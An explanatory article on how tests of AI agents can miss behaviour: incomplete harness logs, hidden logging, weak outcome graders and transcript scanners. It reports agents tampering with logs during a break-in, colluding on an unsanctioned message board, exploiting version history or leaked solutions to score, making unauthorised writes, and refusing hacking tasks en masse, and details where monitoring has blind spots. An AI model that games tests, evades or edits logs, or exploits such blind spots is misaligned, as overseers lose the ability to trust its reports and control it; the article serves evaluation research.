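# Incomplete logging and unobserved behaviour in tests of AI agents

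## What a test harness records and what can escape it

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools such as a command line or a browser. Companies, government institutes and independent evaluators test agents before and after release, and the tests produce logs, which are files that hold the agent's instructions, output, tool calls and score. Many claims about an agent's ability or safety rest on these logs, but they never record everything that happened. A process that the agent started may keep running after the last entry. A crash may destroy entries, and people may never read the ones that survive. The problem is worst for claims of absence, such as the claim that an agent did nothing harmful during a test, because someone who has only the log cannot tell an event that was not recorded from one that did not happen.

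### The parts of a test

A test starts with a task, which consists of instructions and a rule for what counts as success. A run is an agent's single attempt at a task. Evaluators usually make several runs because a model's output varies between attempts. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that turns the model into an agent. The harness is the infrastructure that hosts the agent, supplies tasks, records steps and grades results. The grader, which scores the results, may be code, another language model or a person.

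Terms vary between sources. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a run and "agent harness" for the scaffold. The division used here is closer to that of Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, who also note that the parts overlap in practice. Some benchmarks ship with their own scaffold, and some model providers build tool calling into their interfaces. An agent's instructions can therefore be spread across the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider, and reconstructing them takes work.

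A run produces a transcript and an outcome. The transcript is a step-by-step record of instructions, model output, tool calls and what the tools returned. The outcome, which the grader scores, is the final state of the test environment or the final answer. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books flights, the transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

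Anthropic calls the transcript the "complete record" of a trial, which for its own API means every call to the model and every response. This covers the whole conversation, but it leaves out any file change in the test environment that no message mentions.

### One command, from the model to the log file

In an invented example, an agent has to repair a date-parsing function in a software repository so that the repository's tests pass. According to the repository's instructions, developers should first start a build helper, a small program that polls a job server on the network once a minute and runs any jobs it finds. The agent uses its command-line tool to run a command that starts the helper in the background, discards the helper's output and prints "started".

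What happens to that line depends on the harness. Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has documentation detailed enough to trace it. The model's output arrives in the evaluation process, the program that runs the test. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, Inspect writes a model event with the messages the model received, the tools available to it and its output. The tool's code then runs in the evaluation process too, and only the shell command goes into the sandbox, the isolated machine or container in which the agent is meant to stay. Inspect writes a tool event with the arguments, the returned result and a count of any bytes it cut. It also writes a sandbox event with the command, its exit code and at most 100 lines of output. In the invented run, these entries contain the command line, an exit code of 0 and "started". The model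 receives "started" and moves on to the date-parsing function.

Suppose an agent makes a call that starts a helper program in the container, and the helper keeps running after the call ends. Each event in Inspect's log describes a call. If the helper fetches a job three minutes later and the job opens a file, Inspect records neither action, because no request passed through the evaluation process. The grader later runs the tests, the tests pass, and the score goes into the log. By default, Inspect then deletes the container with whatever the helper left on its disk, though UK AISI's *Sandboxing* describes an option that keeps the container for inspection.

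Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*, part of the documentation for the company's agent software, describes a function that waits for a background job, by default for up to 60 seconds. When the time runs out, the function returns the output so far and the job continues. The record of a foreground command can also be incomplete. Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep at most 10 megabytes of each output stream by default and discard the beginning of anything longer. The call still counts as a success, so the output may be, in UK AISI's words, "silently incomplete". Inspect may also retry a command after a timeout, so a single decision by the model can trigger a command's side effects more than once.

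The helper could reach a job server because of how the container was configured. The container setup that Inspect generates blocks network access. If an evaluator supplies a custom setup, it replaces the generated one entirely, and the container can reach the internet unless the new file repeats the line that blocks the network.

Even a correct block covers only the container. It does not cover tool code in the evaluation process or tools that the model's provider runs on its own machines, such as the hosted code-execution environment listed in UK AISI's *Standard Tools*. *Isolation Levels*, the manual for the test platform of the independent evaluator METR, advises users to treat switching on a provider-run tool as granting network access. A channel (any route by which an agent can have an effect) may therefore lie wholly outside the machine whose events the harness records.

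### Five kinds of gap

A record's coverage is the share of the agent's relevant actions that it contains, and its integrity is whether its contents match what happened. The two are easy to confuse. Khare, in *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, distinguishes them using an example from his own open-source recorder for coding agents. The recorder can link its entries in a chain of cryptographic hashes, so that a later change to an entry breaks the chain. An unbroken chain is good evidence that nobody edited the entries, but no evidence that the recorder received every event, since a child process may have run where the recorder had no hook.

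Behaviour can go missing at five points between the agent's action and the evaluator's judgement:

| Gap | Example from the invented run |
|---|---|
| Never captured | The helper opens a file after the tool call has ended, and Inspect writes no event. |
| Captured but lost | The evaluation process crashes before it saves the run's events. |
| Captured but altered | The scaffold shortens an old message to save space, and the log's copy changes with it. |
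| Captured but withheld from the evaluator | The model's provider stores the reasoning text and hands over a summary. |
| Captured but not read | The command that started the helper sits at step 212 of a transcript that nobody opens. |

Well-maintained software has had faults of the first three kinds. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists fixes to Inspect from October 2026. One closed a route that let agent commands bypass transcript recording. Another stopped Inspect from dropping one task's sandbox events while a different task was suppressing its own. A third stopped logged model inputs and outputs from changing when an agent later edited a message in place. The list does not give the number of runs affected, and it can include only faults that someone found.

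Ordinary settings can also cause log data to be lost. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect saves finished attempts less often when it runs more attempts at once, so fewer can be recovered after an interruption. A repair command described in UK AISI's *inspect log* can rebuild the log of a crashed run from a temporary database, though by default it marks attempts that were in progress as cancelled. Correcting a score with Inspect's editing function need not damage the log's integrity, because the log keeps the original value and can record who made the change and why.

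Those who withhold logs usually have understandable reasons. Kirgis and colleagues expect benchmark creators and model developers to object to releasing logs because of trade secrets, privacy and contamination (the leak of test material into later training data), and they propose redaction and gated access as a compromise. Providers often summarise or withhold a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, though they may show it in full. Outside investigations face the same limit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and readers have to rely on their statement that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

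Logs go unread mainly because there is too much to read. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a cybersecurity test of 40 tasks, each run ten times with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run. Testing one model could therefore use as much as a billion tokens. They call reading every transcript in a large dataset impractical and instead use scanners, programs that search transcripts for a particular behaviour. Their first scanner looked for phrases typical of a refusal and missed refusals worded differently. Their worked example also filters out incomplete runs before analysis. This is sensible for comparing scores but risky when looking for misbehaviour, because a run may have broken off for a reason connected to misbehaviour.

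### Hidden logging

Hidden logging means recording that the agent under test does not see and cannot access. An agent that sees the recording may behave differently, and one that can access the logs may edit or delete them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026) lists attempts to tamper with logs among the agents' actions in that incident.

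An agent normally cannot reach Inspect's ordinary log, because the evaluation process writes it outside the container. A folder shared between the container and the host machine can remove this protection. UK AISI warns that an agent with write access to such a folder could change files outside its sandbox, including the file that sets the privileges of later runs. Inspect has blocked these folders by default since October 2026.

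Hiding the recording from the model is harder, because small details of the test infrastructure can reveal it. Dubois and colleagues mention the AgentHarm benchmark, where error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark" and so revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers noticed this only later. METR tries to prevent such leaks. When its platform rejects a request for a provider-run tool, the error message does not name the setting that caused the rejection, because the request may have come from the model under test.

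Recording can also slow programs down. One of METR's sandbox types makes each program wait to start until the start has been recorded. When METR measured this on half a processor, a loop that started one program after another made about 35 starts a second, compared with about 410 in a configuration without the wait. An agent that timed its own commands could in principle notice a difference of that size.

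Being hidden does nothing for coverage. A recorder of network connections that no agent could ever detect still contains no file reads.

### Why some gaps are beyond repair

Let *h* stand for everything that happened in a run, and *O(h)* for the record of it that reaches the grader or reviewer. Any verdict on the run is then some function *g* of the record, *g(O(h))*. Now suppose that two histories leave the same record:

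*O(h₁) = O(h₂)*, and therefore *g(O(h₁)) = g(O(h₂))* for every *g*.

Replacing the grader with a stronger model, or with a patient expert, changes *g*. It does not affect the equation.

The invented run has two such histories. In *h₁* the agent starts the helper, the job server has no jobs, the agent repairs the function and the tests pass. In *h₂* the agent produces the same output at every step, but the server has one job waiting. The helper runs the job, which reads a file of access keys in the container and sends the contents to an outside address. The model receives no message about this, and the tests pass. Both logs contain the same command, exit code, edits and score, and the word "started".

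The log can support the claim that the tests passed, because that is true in both histories. It can't show whether data left the sandbox, because none did in *h₁* and some did in *h₂*. In general, a record settles a claim only if the claim is true in every history that could have produced the record, or false in every one.

Probabilities do not get around this. If *r* is the record that both histories are certain to leave, Bayes' rule gives

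*P(h₁ | r) / P(h₂ | r) = P(h₁) / P(h₂)*.

Reading the log does not change the odds. A reviewer may still have excellent grounds for thinking *h₁* far more likely, for instance because the job server belongs to the evaluator and has never held a job, but those grounds come from knowledge of the server rather than from the log.

A second record can distinguish the two. Suppose the host machine keeps a list, *N(h)*, of the container's network connections, with addresses and times. The reviewer now has *(O(h), N(h))*, in which *h₂* differs by one connection to an unfamiliar address. But *N(h)* covers only network connections. If the job in another history, *h₃*, copies the keys to another folder in the container and sends nothing, *h₃* and *h₁* still look alike.

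The same reasoning explains why some of the five gaps are more serious than others. A record is captured, stored, released and then read, and each stage has only what the previous one passed on. A transcript that nobody has read can still be read later, but if two different histories produce the same record at capture, no later stage can distinguish them, and the only remedy is to capture more in the next run.

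Kirgis and colleagues argue against scoring agents by outcome alone. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considers it, even though the difference matters for safety. They conclude that evaluators must read logs. The same argument applies to transcripts, since two agents can differ in ways that don't appear in what was recorded.

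### Which record each claim needs

"It solved the task" is a claim about the final state, so checking it requires evidence of the outcome, not just the agent's own report. For the flight agent, that means querying the database. For the invented run, the grader has to run the tests itself before the container disappears. When a record says "Test suite passed", Khare asks whether the recorder captured the command and its exit code or only copied the phrase from the agent's summary. The two deserve different degrees of trust, so he proposes that recording tools label each fact as observed, inferred, truncated, missing and so on.

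To establish that an agent solved a task as its designer intended, a reviewer needs a record of the steps it took as well as the final state. Anthropic found that its model Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the version history left over from previous trials. The final state may look the same whether the agent reached a correct answer this way or honestly, but the transcript contains the commands that opened the history. The transcript must also include the agent's instructions, because whether an action is a shortcut depends on what the agent was allowed to do. Kirgis and colleagues note that the steps of a run may be enough to identify capable actions, but that a charge of reward hacking (getting the score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task) also requires the full set of instructions and constraints.

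The claim "It did nothing else" is much harder to support. It covers every channel, so a single unrecorded channel leaves it unproven. A transcript cannot establish it, as the build helper example shows. The evaluator needs records made where effects occur: process starts, file changes, network connections, and the provider's own logs for any tool that the provider runs. Some sandboxes now produce part of this evidence. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* describes a log of network connections, process starts and stops, and decisions under the sandbox's file-access policy. Such a log contains much more than a transcript does, but it does not list every file read or written. The evaluator also needs some reason to believe that the logging was working during the run in question.

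### Four views and three questions

Evaluators disagree about which of these claims a test has to support, and so about what it has to record. Some think tests should measure final outcomes, and that how the agent reaches them is largely up to the agent. Others think scores mean little until someone has read the transcripts. A third view is that evaluators must also keep records outside the transcript. The incidents of 2026 bear most directly on this view. In one of them, METR (2026) reports, roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A fourth view, in reply to the third, is that external records can establish what an agent did but not what it intended.

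These views differ on how much a given set of logs is missing, what an evaluator can conclude when a search of the logs finds nothing bad, and how to test a harness for gaps. One possible test is to plant a known event and check whether the logs contain it.

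## The view that final outcomes are the right thing to measure

Supporters of outcome grading judge an agent by the state it leaves behind. In Anthropic's flight-booking example, the agent passes if the reservation is in the database when the run ends and fails if it isn't, whatever the agent told the customer.

### The case for grading outcomes

Checking a final state with a database query takes little effort, and no more after ten thousand steps than after ten. Someone reading transcripts, by contrast, may face the billion tokens per model that Dubois and colleagues describe. The query also returns the same result every time it is run on the same data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this point about τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which agents handle customer-service requests for an airline and a retailer. The grader compares the final database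 with a target, so nobody has to judge subjectively whether the agent succeeded.

Graders that rely on a language model are less consistent than graders that use code. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official graders of six benchmarks, one of which uses a model to judge final answers. Given the same input twice, this model changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. It was also grading outcomes, so the gain in consistency comes from using code to check them.

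Outcome grading also leaves the agent free to choose its method. Anthropic found that graders which require certain tool calls in a certain order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. It advises grading "what the agent produced, not the path it took". *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) follows this rule in a benchmark of 507 business tasks, where an agent may look things up in any order and recover from a failed tool call without losing marks.

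A state check can still fail an agent for an original solution if its target leaves out an acceptable result. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better deal. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that designers include every end state that a successful agent could reach.

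The strongest reason for checking outcomes is that an agent may give a false account of its work, as in the flight example. Zhang and colleagues used coding agents to write graders and noticed that some of these graders passed attempts in which the dialogue contradicted the database. They added a rule that graders should go by the database whenever the two disagree.

*STAGE-Claw* (2026) measures how much scores can change when a test doesn't check the real state. In one version of its tasks, agents had to make real changes with their tools. In the other, the environment returned text describing the changes that should have followed. The comparison covers only two models, but both scored higher in the text version, which hid failures such as invalid writes and missing files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 66.7 in the text version and 59.8 in the real one, and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 64.6 and 59.7.

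### Answering cheating with better design

An agent may reach the right final state by cheating, for instance by finding the answers. Defenders of outcome grading reply that this is a fault in the test, which the designer should fix. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound test: an agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure, and the grader should pass the agent if and only if it completed the task. A test breaks the first condition if the agent can access the answers, and the second if the grader is weak.

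They turned these conditions into a checklist, based on 17 benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. Designers should start every run in an environment with nothing left over from earlier runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and hold back a private set of tests. The grader should check the parts of the environment that ought to stay the same as well as those that ought to change. Designers should also try the grader on a solver that gets every task right and on an agent that does nothing.

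When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found faulty grading in seven and faulty tasks in seven. SWE-Lancer, a test of software engineering, kept its test files where the agent could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything. KernelBench tested code for graphics processors on inputs with random values but did not vary their shape or memory layout, which made the share of correct programs look 31 percentage points too high. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to websites after the benchmark's release broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

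Each of these faults has a specific fix. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that some of the same researchers had helped build, changes based on the checklist reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. But major AI companies were already using most of these benchmarks when Zhu and colleagues found the faults. Zhang and colleagues cite a more recent exploit that earned full marks on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving any tasks.

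*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models. The agents cannot reach the held-out test data, and a separate evaluator computes their scores with standard code. Even so, another agent reads every transcript for signs of cheating. Anthropic likewise tells developers to read transcripts before they trust a score.

### The agent that does nothing

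Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent, which ends the run immediately without calling a tool or answering the customer, scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 35%. On the retail tasks, the do-nothing agent scored 6%. One would expect it to score zero on both sets of tasks, because it has no ability to measure.

This happens because some tasks require the agent to refuse. For example, a customer may ask to cancel a ticket that the airline does not refund. A good agent looks up the ticket, reads the rules and declines, which leaves the database unchanged. The do-nothing agent also leaves it unchanged. The check correctly requires an unchanged database, but both agents meet that requirement, so the result doesn't show whether the agent considered the request or did nothing.

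To deal with this, designers can require the agent's final message to include a piece of information, such as the reason for the refusal, though an agent may be able to meet an easy requirement by guessing. An agent that just printed the whole database scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. Designers can also follow Anthropic's general advice to test both cases where an action is right and cases where it is wrong. If each task with a non-refundable ticket is paired with a refundable one, and the agent must handle both correctly to pass, an agent that does nothing scores zero.

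Both the test and the repairs are simple, but few designers had used them. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, and only one reported a result for any trivial agent. The problem also persisted in τ²-bench. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found that an agent could earn full marks by doing nothing in 23 of them, all airline tasks.

A score of zero for the do-nothing agent is only weak evidence that the grader is good. Zhang and colleagues also built near-misses, which are correct solutions with one step removed or one value slightly changed. On 33 of the 146 tasks, the grader rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss. On those 33 tasks, it caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses per task. On 36 of 106 tasks, the coding benchmark DeepSWE gave full marks to a reference solution with a piece missing.

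### What a state check leaves out

A state check covers only the parts of the state that its author chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that the grader for one data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. An agent could assign every transaction to "unknown customer" and still receive full marks.

Side effects are harder to cover, because they can occur anywhere. In a hypothetical task, a clinic asks an agent to move one patient's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent changes the correct row in the appointments table, but it also switches off text-message reminders for every patient, a setting stored in a separate table. A grader that checks only for the Thursday appointment passes the run.

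Let *R* be the set of database changes that the task requires and *A* the set of changes that the agent made. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) counts a run as a success when *R ⊆ A*, so extra changes cost the agent nothing. A stricter grader requires *A = R*. The two rules give these verdicts on five possible runs at the clinic:

| What the agent did | *R ⊆ A* | *A = R* |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the appointment | Pass | Pass |
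| Moved it and switched off everyone's reminders | Pass | Fail |
| Moved it and added a harmless note to the patient's file | Pass | Fail |
| Moved it, switched off everyone's reminders and later switched them back on | Pass | Pass |
| Moved it and sent the patient list to an outside address | Pass | Pass |

The strict rule catches the missing reminders, but it also fails the agent that added a harmless note, so it loses some of the tolerance for unexpected solutions that made outcome grading attractive. Neither rule catches the last two runs. In one, reminders that fell due while the system was off never went out, but the final settings are correct. In the other, sending out the patient list left every table unchanged.

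Benchmarks differ in how much of the final state they check. Zhu and colleagues credit τ-bench with comparing the whole database, and fault OSWorld and the web-browsing benchmark WebArena for checking only the states relevant to the task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* compares the whole final state and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. *ComplexMCP* (2026) uses one rate for required changes that the agent completed and another for changes to things it should have left alone.

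Some failures happen in the conversation and don't show up in a database. *CXBench* (2026) notes that τ-bench's creators acknowledged that an agent can produce a correct outcome while breaking policy, for example by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 received full marks but a language-model judge reported a breach of procedure. A review confirmed the breach in 30 of them. In some, the agent had offered compensation that the policy did not allow, and in others it had misstated the cancellation rules. The judge was therefore usually right when it reported a breach, but this result does not measure how common such breaches are.

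### Why adding checks helps only with foreseen side effects

The clinic can add a check on reminder settings or search outgoing mail for patient lists. Each new check closes one gap, but its author has to think of the side effect first.

A designer can avoid part of this work by listing what the agent may change and treating every other change as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. Each task has a list of goals and a separate list of permitted writes, so a write that nobody anticipated still counts against the agent. At the clinic, such a list could allow the harmless note and forbid any change to the reminders.

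Eleven models met the goals in 89.2% of their runs, and in 12.8% of those successful runs they also made an unauthorised write. The 12.8% figure overstates the problem on ordinary requests because it includes deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the agent is supposed to ask a question before acting. These tasks have no goals to meet, so every run on them counts as successful. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised write.

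The list of permitted writes depends on someone deciding what the user authorised, and people sometimes disagree. Three annotators reached a clear majority on 78 writes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of them, but reached no clear majority on others. The method ignores reads, so an agent may open any message. It would catch reminders that were switched off and back on, because it works from the sequence of tool calls, but this requires the transcript as well as the final state.

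Comparing everything in a database, or listing everything permitted there, catches changes that nobody predicted, but only within that database. A designer who never considered the mail server will not compare its state either. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about cheating when they argue that better benchmark design "cannot anticipate every exploit". Side effects may be harder to catch than exploits. An exploit often produces a suspiciously high score, which gives designers a reason to investigate, but a side effect outside the compared state does not change the score.

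### When an outcome is enough

Checking the final outcome is enough to support a claim about the final state, such as that a reservation exists or that a repaired program passes its tests. It is also enough to find out whether a new version of an agent still completes the tasks the old one completed, provided the tasks and graders are the same.

An evaluator who claims from a score that an agent has a certain ability also needs evidence that the grader can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure for getting this evidence. The grader must pass a reference solution, and must pass some attempts and fail others. Deleting one of its checks should change at least one verdict. A person must resolve every unexpected verdict, and three repeated runs must agree. The researchers consider this procedure necessary but not sufficient, because it tests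 the grader only on wrong answers they thought to build.

In some environments, the final outcome can also show that the agent changed nothing else. In τ-bench, the agent can alter only the database, so comparing the whole database gives good evidence that it left no unwanted lasting change. An agent with a command line and a network connection can affect far more than any one comparison covers. The designer would have to compare every system the agent can reach, both during the run and at the end.

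Evaluators could test whether outcomes are enough to support a broader claim by examining much fuller records of a large sample of passing runs and counting the violations that the outcome check missed. If they found almost none, they could rely on outcomes for that claim, with that agent and similar tasks. They would need to repeat the test for a more capable model, which may find shortcuts that the earlier one did not.

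## The view that transcripts must be read

Defenders of outcome grading can check a broad claim by comparing scores with fuller records of the same runs. Companies and public bodies use scores to decide whether to release or use an agent, and these decisions depend on inferences that no one can check from a pass rate. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to make such comparisons routinely, through log analysis, the systematic study of a run's inputs, the agent's actions and the outputs. An adequate log contains the agent's full instructions, each of its steps, and the grader's input, rubric and decision.

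### Three ways a score can mislead

A score can overstate an agent's ability, as when the agent copies a bug fix from a repository's version history, or understate it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks METR uses, that led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, overly strict grading of numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

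A score can also measure an agent's ability accurately and still predict little about how useful the agent will be in practice. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real projects, often because the code is hard to read or ignores the project's standards. However, performance on one set of cybersecurity tasks kept rising as agents used up to 50 million tokens, so a test that stops agents much earlier may underrate an agent that a customer allows to continue.

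Finally, a score can hide harm. An agent that fails because of a syntax error and an agent that fails because it deleted a whole branch of a repository both get zero. Passing runs have the same problem. In a study of web agents that had to follow a policy document, nearly 40% of successful tasks involved a violation. Kirgis and colleagues also mention a run in which OpenAI's model o3 searched a task's metadata for a leaked solution, didn't find one, and was scored as an ordinary failure.

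### Objections and replies

Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfect benchmark would make log analysis unnecessary, but they doubt that designers can foresee every exploit, especially in long tasks where success is ambiguous. Logs are also useful after a benchmark has been corrected, because the correction doesn't show which earlier scores are unreliable. SWE-bench publishes the logs behind its leaderboard entries. When users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a repository's version history, others could review those logs to assess the damage, according to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, a guide from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

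Evaluators run benchmarks to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so how it succeeded matters even to someone who cares only about results. An agent that found the answer in a leftover file, for example, may fail once the file is gone. Some critics reply that a success should count however it was achieved, since an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen route has still shown some kind of ability. The argument for examining the route is convincing where the score serves as a prediction, but weaker where the tested outcome is itself what the user wants.

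A more practical worry is that log analysis has the same faults as the tests it checks. Language models do most of the reading, and somebody has to evaluate those models too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a finished text is much easier than acting coherently for thousands of steps, so a model that is an unreliable agent can still be a competent reader. They add that log analysis costs less than further test runs and that reading a few logs closely yields more information. They don't measure this trade-off, and several of them work for organisations that make log-analysis tools.

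Kirgis and colleagues claim that log analysis is necessary but not sufficient for credible evaluation. The claim that it is necessary is too strong for a narrow question about a final state, but much more plausible when people use scores to draw conclusions about ability, usefulness and safety.

### How evaluators build and test a scanner

Dubois and colleagues describe a procedure in seven steps, from defining the purpose of an analysis to using its results. Their example is the scanner for refusals that replaced their failed keyword search. The models they tested had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a system or examine its files to find a hidden string called a flag.

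The work starts with a question, which here was whether the test had measured skill at all. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the question determines which of the scanner's mistakes matter. If the aim is to find agents that delete databases, the scanner should raise too many alarms rather than too few, because cases are expected to be few and a person can check each alarm by hand. Measuring how a behaviour affects success requires keeping both false alarms and misses low.

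The evaluators then assemble the logs and read some of them. Dubois and colleagues advise choosing transcripts of different lengths and scores, and any that look odd, such as a success after very few steps or a failure on an easy task by a model that solved harder ones. In the Cybench transcripts, they found agents that called key steps too dangerous and agents that stopped halfway.

This reading produced a definition with four labels. An agent that earnestly tries to solve the task gets "no refusal", and one that refuses at some point but makes real progress gets "partial refusal". An agent that avoids the task without saying so gets "indirect refusal", and one that keeps refusing and never attempts the task gets "critical refusal". Dubois and colleagues had the scanner read whole transcripts because one that stopped at the first refusal, though cheaper, would have mislabelled agents that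 refused and later complied.

The scanner is a language model that receives a transcript, the definitions and a request for a label. In early trials it sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so the prompt had to state its job explicitly. Dubois and colleagues also recommend asking for an explanation before the label, and for the numbers of the messages that support it, because scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of long transcripts. Splitting the transcript helps, but a scanner that sees only one part can't notice when the agent contradicts itself in another.

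CAISI deliberately began with scanners that flagged too much. One flagged any internet search, and another flagged any successful solution that differed from the intended one. Reviewers read the flagged cases and narrowed the definitions. CAISI also ran several models on the same transcripts, used their disagreements to find unclear rules, and gave the scanners the intended solution to each task. Without the solutions, the scanners often misclassified legitimate ways of finding a flag as cheating.

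To validate a scanner, people label a set of transcripts by hand and compare. Let *a* be the number of transcripts that contain the behaviour and that the scanner flags, *b* the number it flags wrongly, and *c* the number it misses. Then

*precision = a / (a + b)* and *sensitivity = a / (a + c)*.

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the harder of the two to measure. Checking the flagged transcripts gives *a* and *b*, but finding *c* requires reading transcripts the scanner did not flag. Dubois and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to sample these as well. The people who label them should ideally not know what the scanner decided.

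The refusal scanner scored 0.998 on 400 samples for the simple question of whether the agent refused. This is an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. The result is weaker evidence than it looks. One researcher supplied the labels, and the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model but credits the score to Claude Sonnet 4. After looking at the results, Dubois and colleagues also widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and called the challenge unsolvable, then checked the new version against the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using a validation set that was not used to refine the definition, since a scanner adjusted to fit known cases may do worse on new ones.

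The last step is to relate the labels to the scores. If nearly all the cheating occurs in runs that failed anyway, it has not inflated the score much. A common measure is the risk ratio, the success rate of runs with a behaviour divided by that of runs without it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that agents which used tools to check their answers were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't show that checking caused the success, because an agent may only get as far as checking an answer on tasks it finds easy.

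### Refusals and faulty tasks that lowered scores

The UK AI Security Institute tested nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, on 71 private hacking tasks, and each model made ten attempts at each task. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. The institute's researchers read a sample of failed attempts, calculated simple statistics for the whole set, and then ran keyword searches and scanners on part of it.

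The length of the transcripts revealed the most serious fault. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which the institute calls B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these apologies through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A pass rate counts such runs as failures, the same as runs in which B4 tried the task but lacked the skill.

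Older models from the same developer gave up less openly. They often said the task was impossible or asked the user for more information, and they tended to do so without making tool calls, which used up the agent's budget without any work on the task. The institute concluded that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate, but its data can't show how much higher.

In the case study by Kirgis and colleagues, the faults lay in the tasks. They examined the results of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. The measure was pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. For an agent that succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is

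*C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)*,

where *C(n, 5)* is the number of ways to choose five runs out of *n*. The score is the average over all tasks. This is a strict measure. An agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten gets 56/252, or about 22%, for that task.

Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, including one in which the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. When Kirgis and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which suggests that the faults had nearly halved the agents' measured reliability.

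However, the two figures describe different sets of tasks. Kirgis and colleagues did not repair the faulty tasks and run the agents again, so nobody knows what the agents would have scored on 50 sound ones. The averages imply that pass^5 on the omitted tasks was about 1.6%. Either broken or very hard tasks would produce a figure like that, and the search for faulty tasks began with those that almost every agent failed. The evidence that the omitted tasks are broken is a manual check of each one and a separate review by a team at Amazon, which flagged 20 of the same 25.

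The search also applied its rubric only to failed runs, so it could not find tasks that agents passed without deserving to. The airline tasks have that problem, since an agent that did nothing had scored 38% on them. The corrected figure of 40.0% may therefore be too high.

This case also provides some of the best published evidence on how well language models read transcripts. Two models applied the rubric to all 50 tasks. The table compares their verdicts and the Amazon team's with the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues identified by hand.

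| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Flagged by this reviewer alone | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The models missed few problems but flagged too many tasks. An evaluator who accepted GPT-5's list would have thrown out 12 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. This is a reason to use models to find candidates for people to check, rather than using the models' totals directly. The human reviewers also disagreed on nine of 50 tasks, so the reference labels are uncertain.

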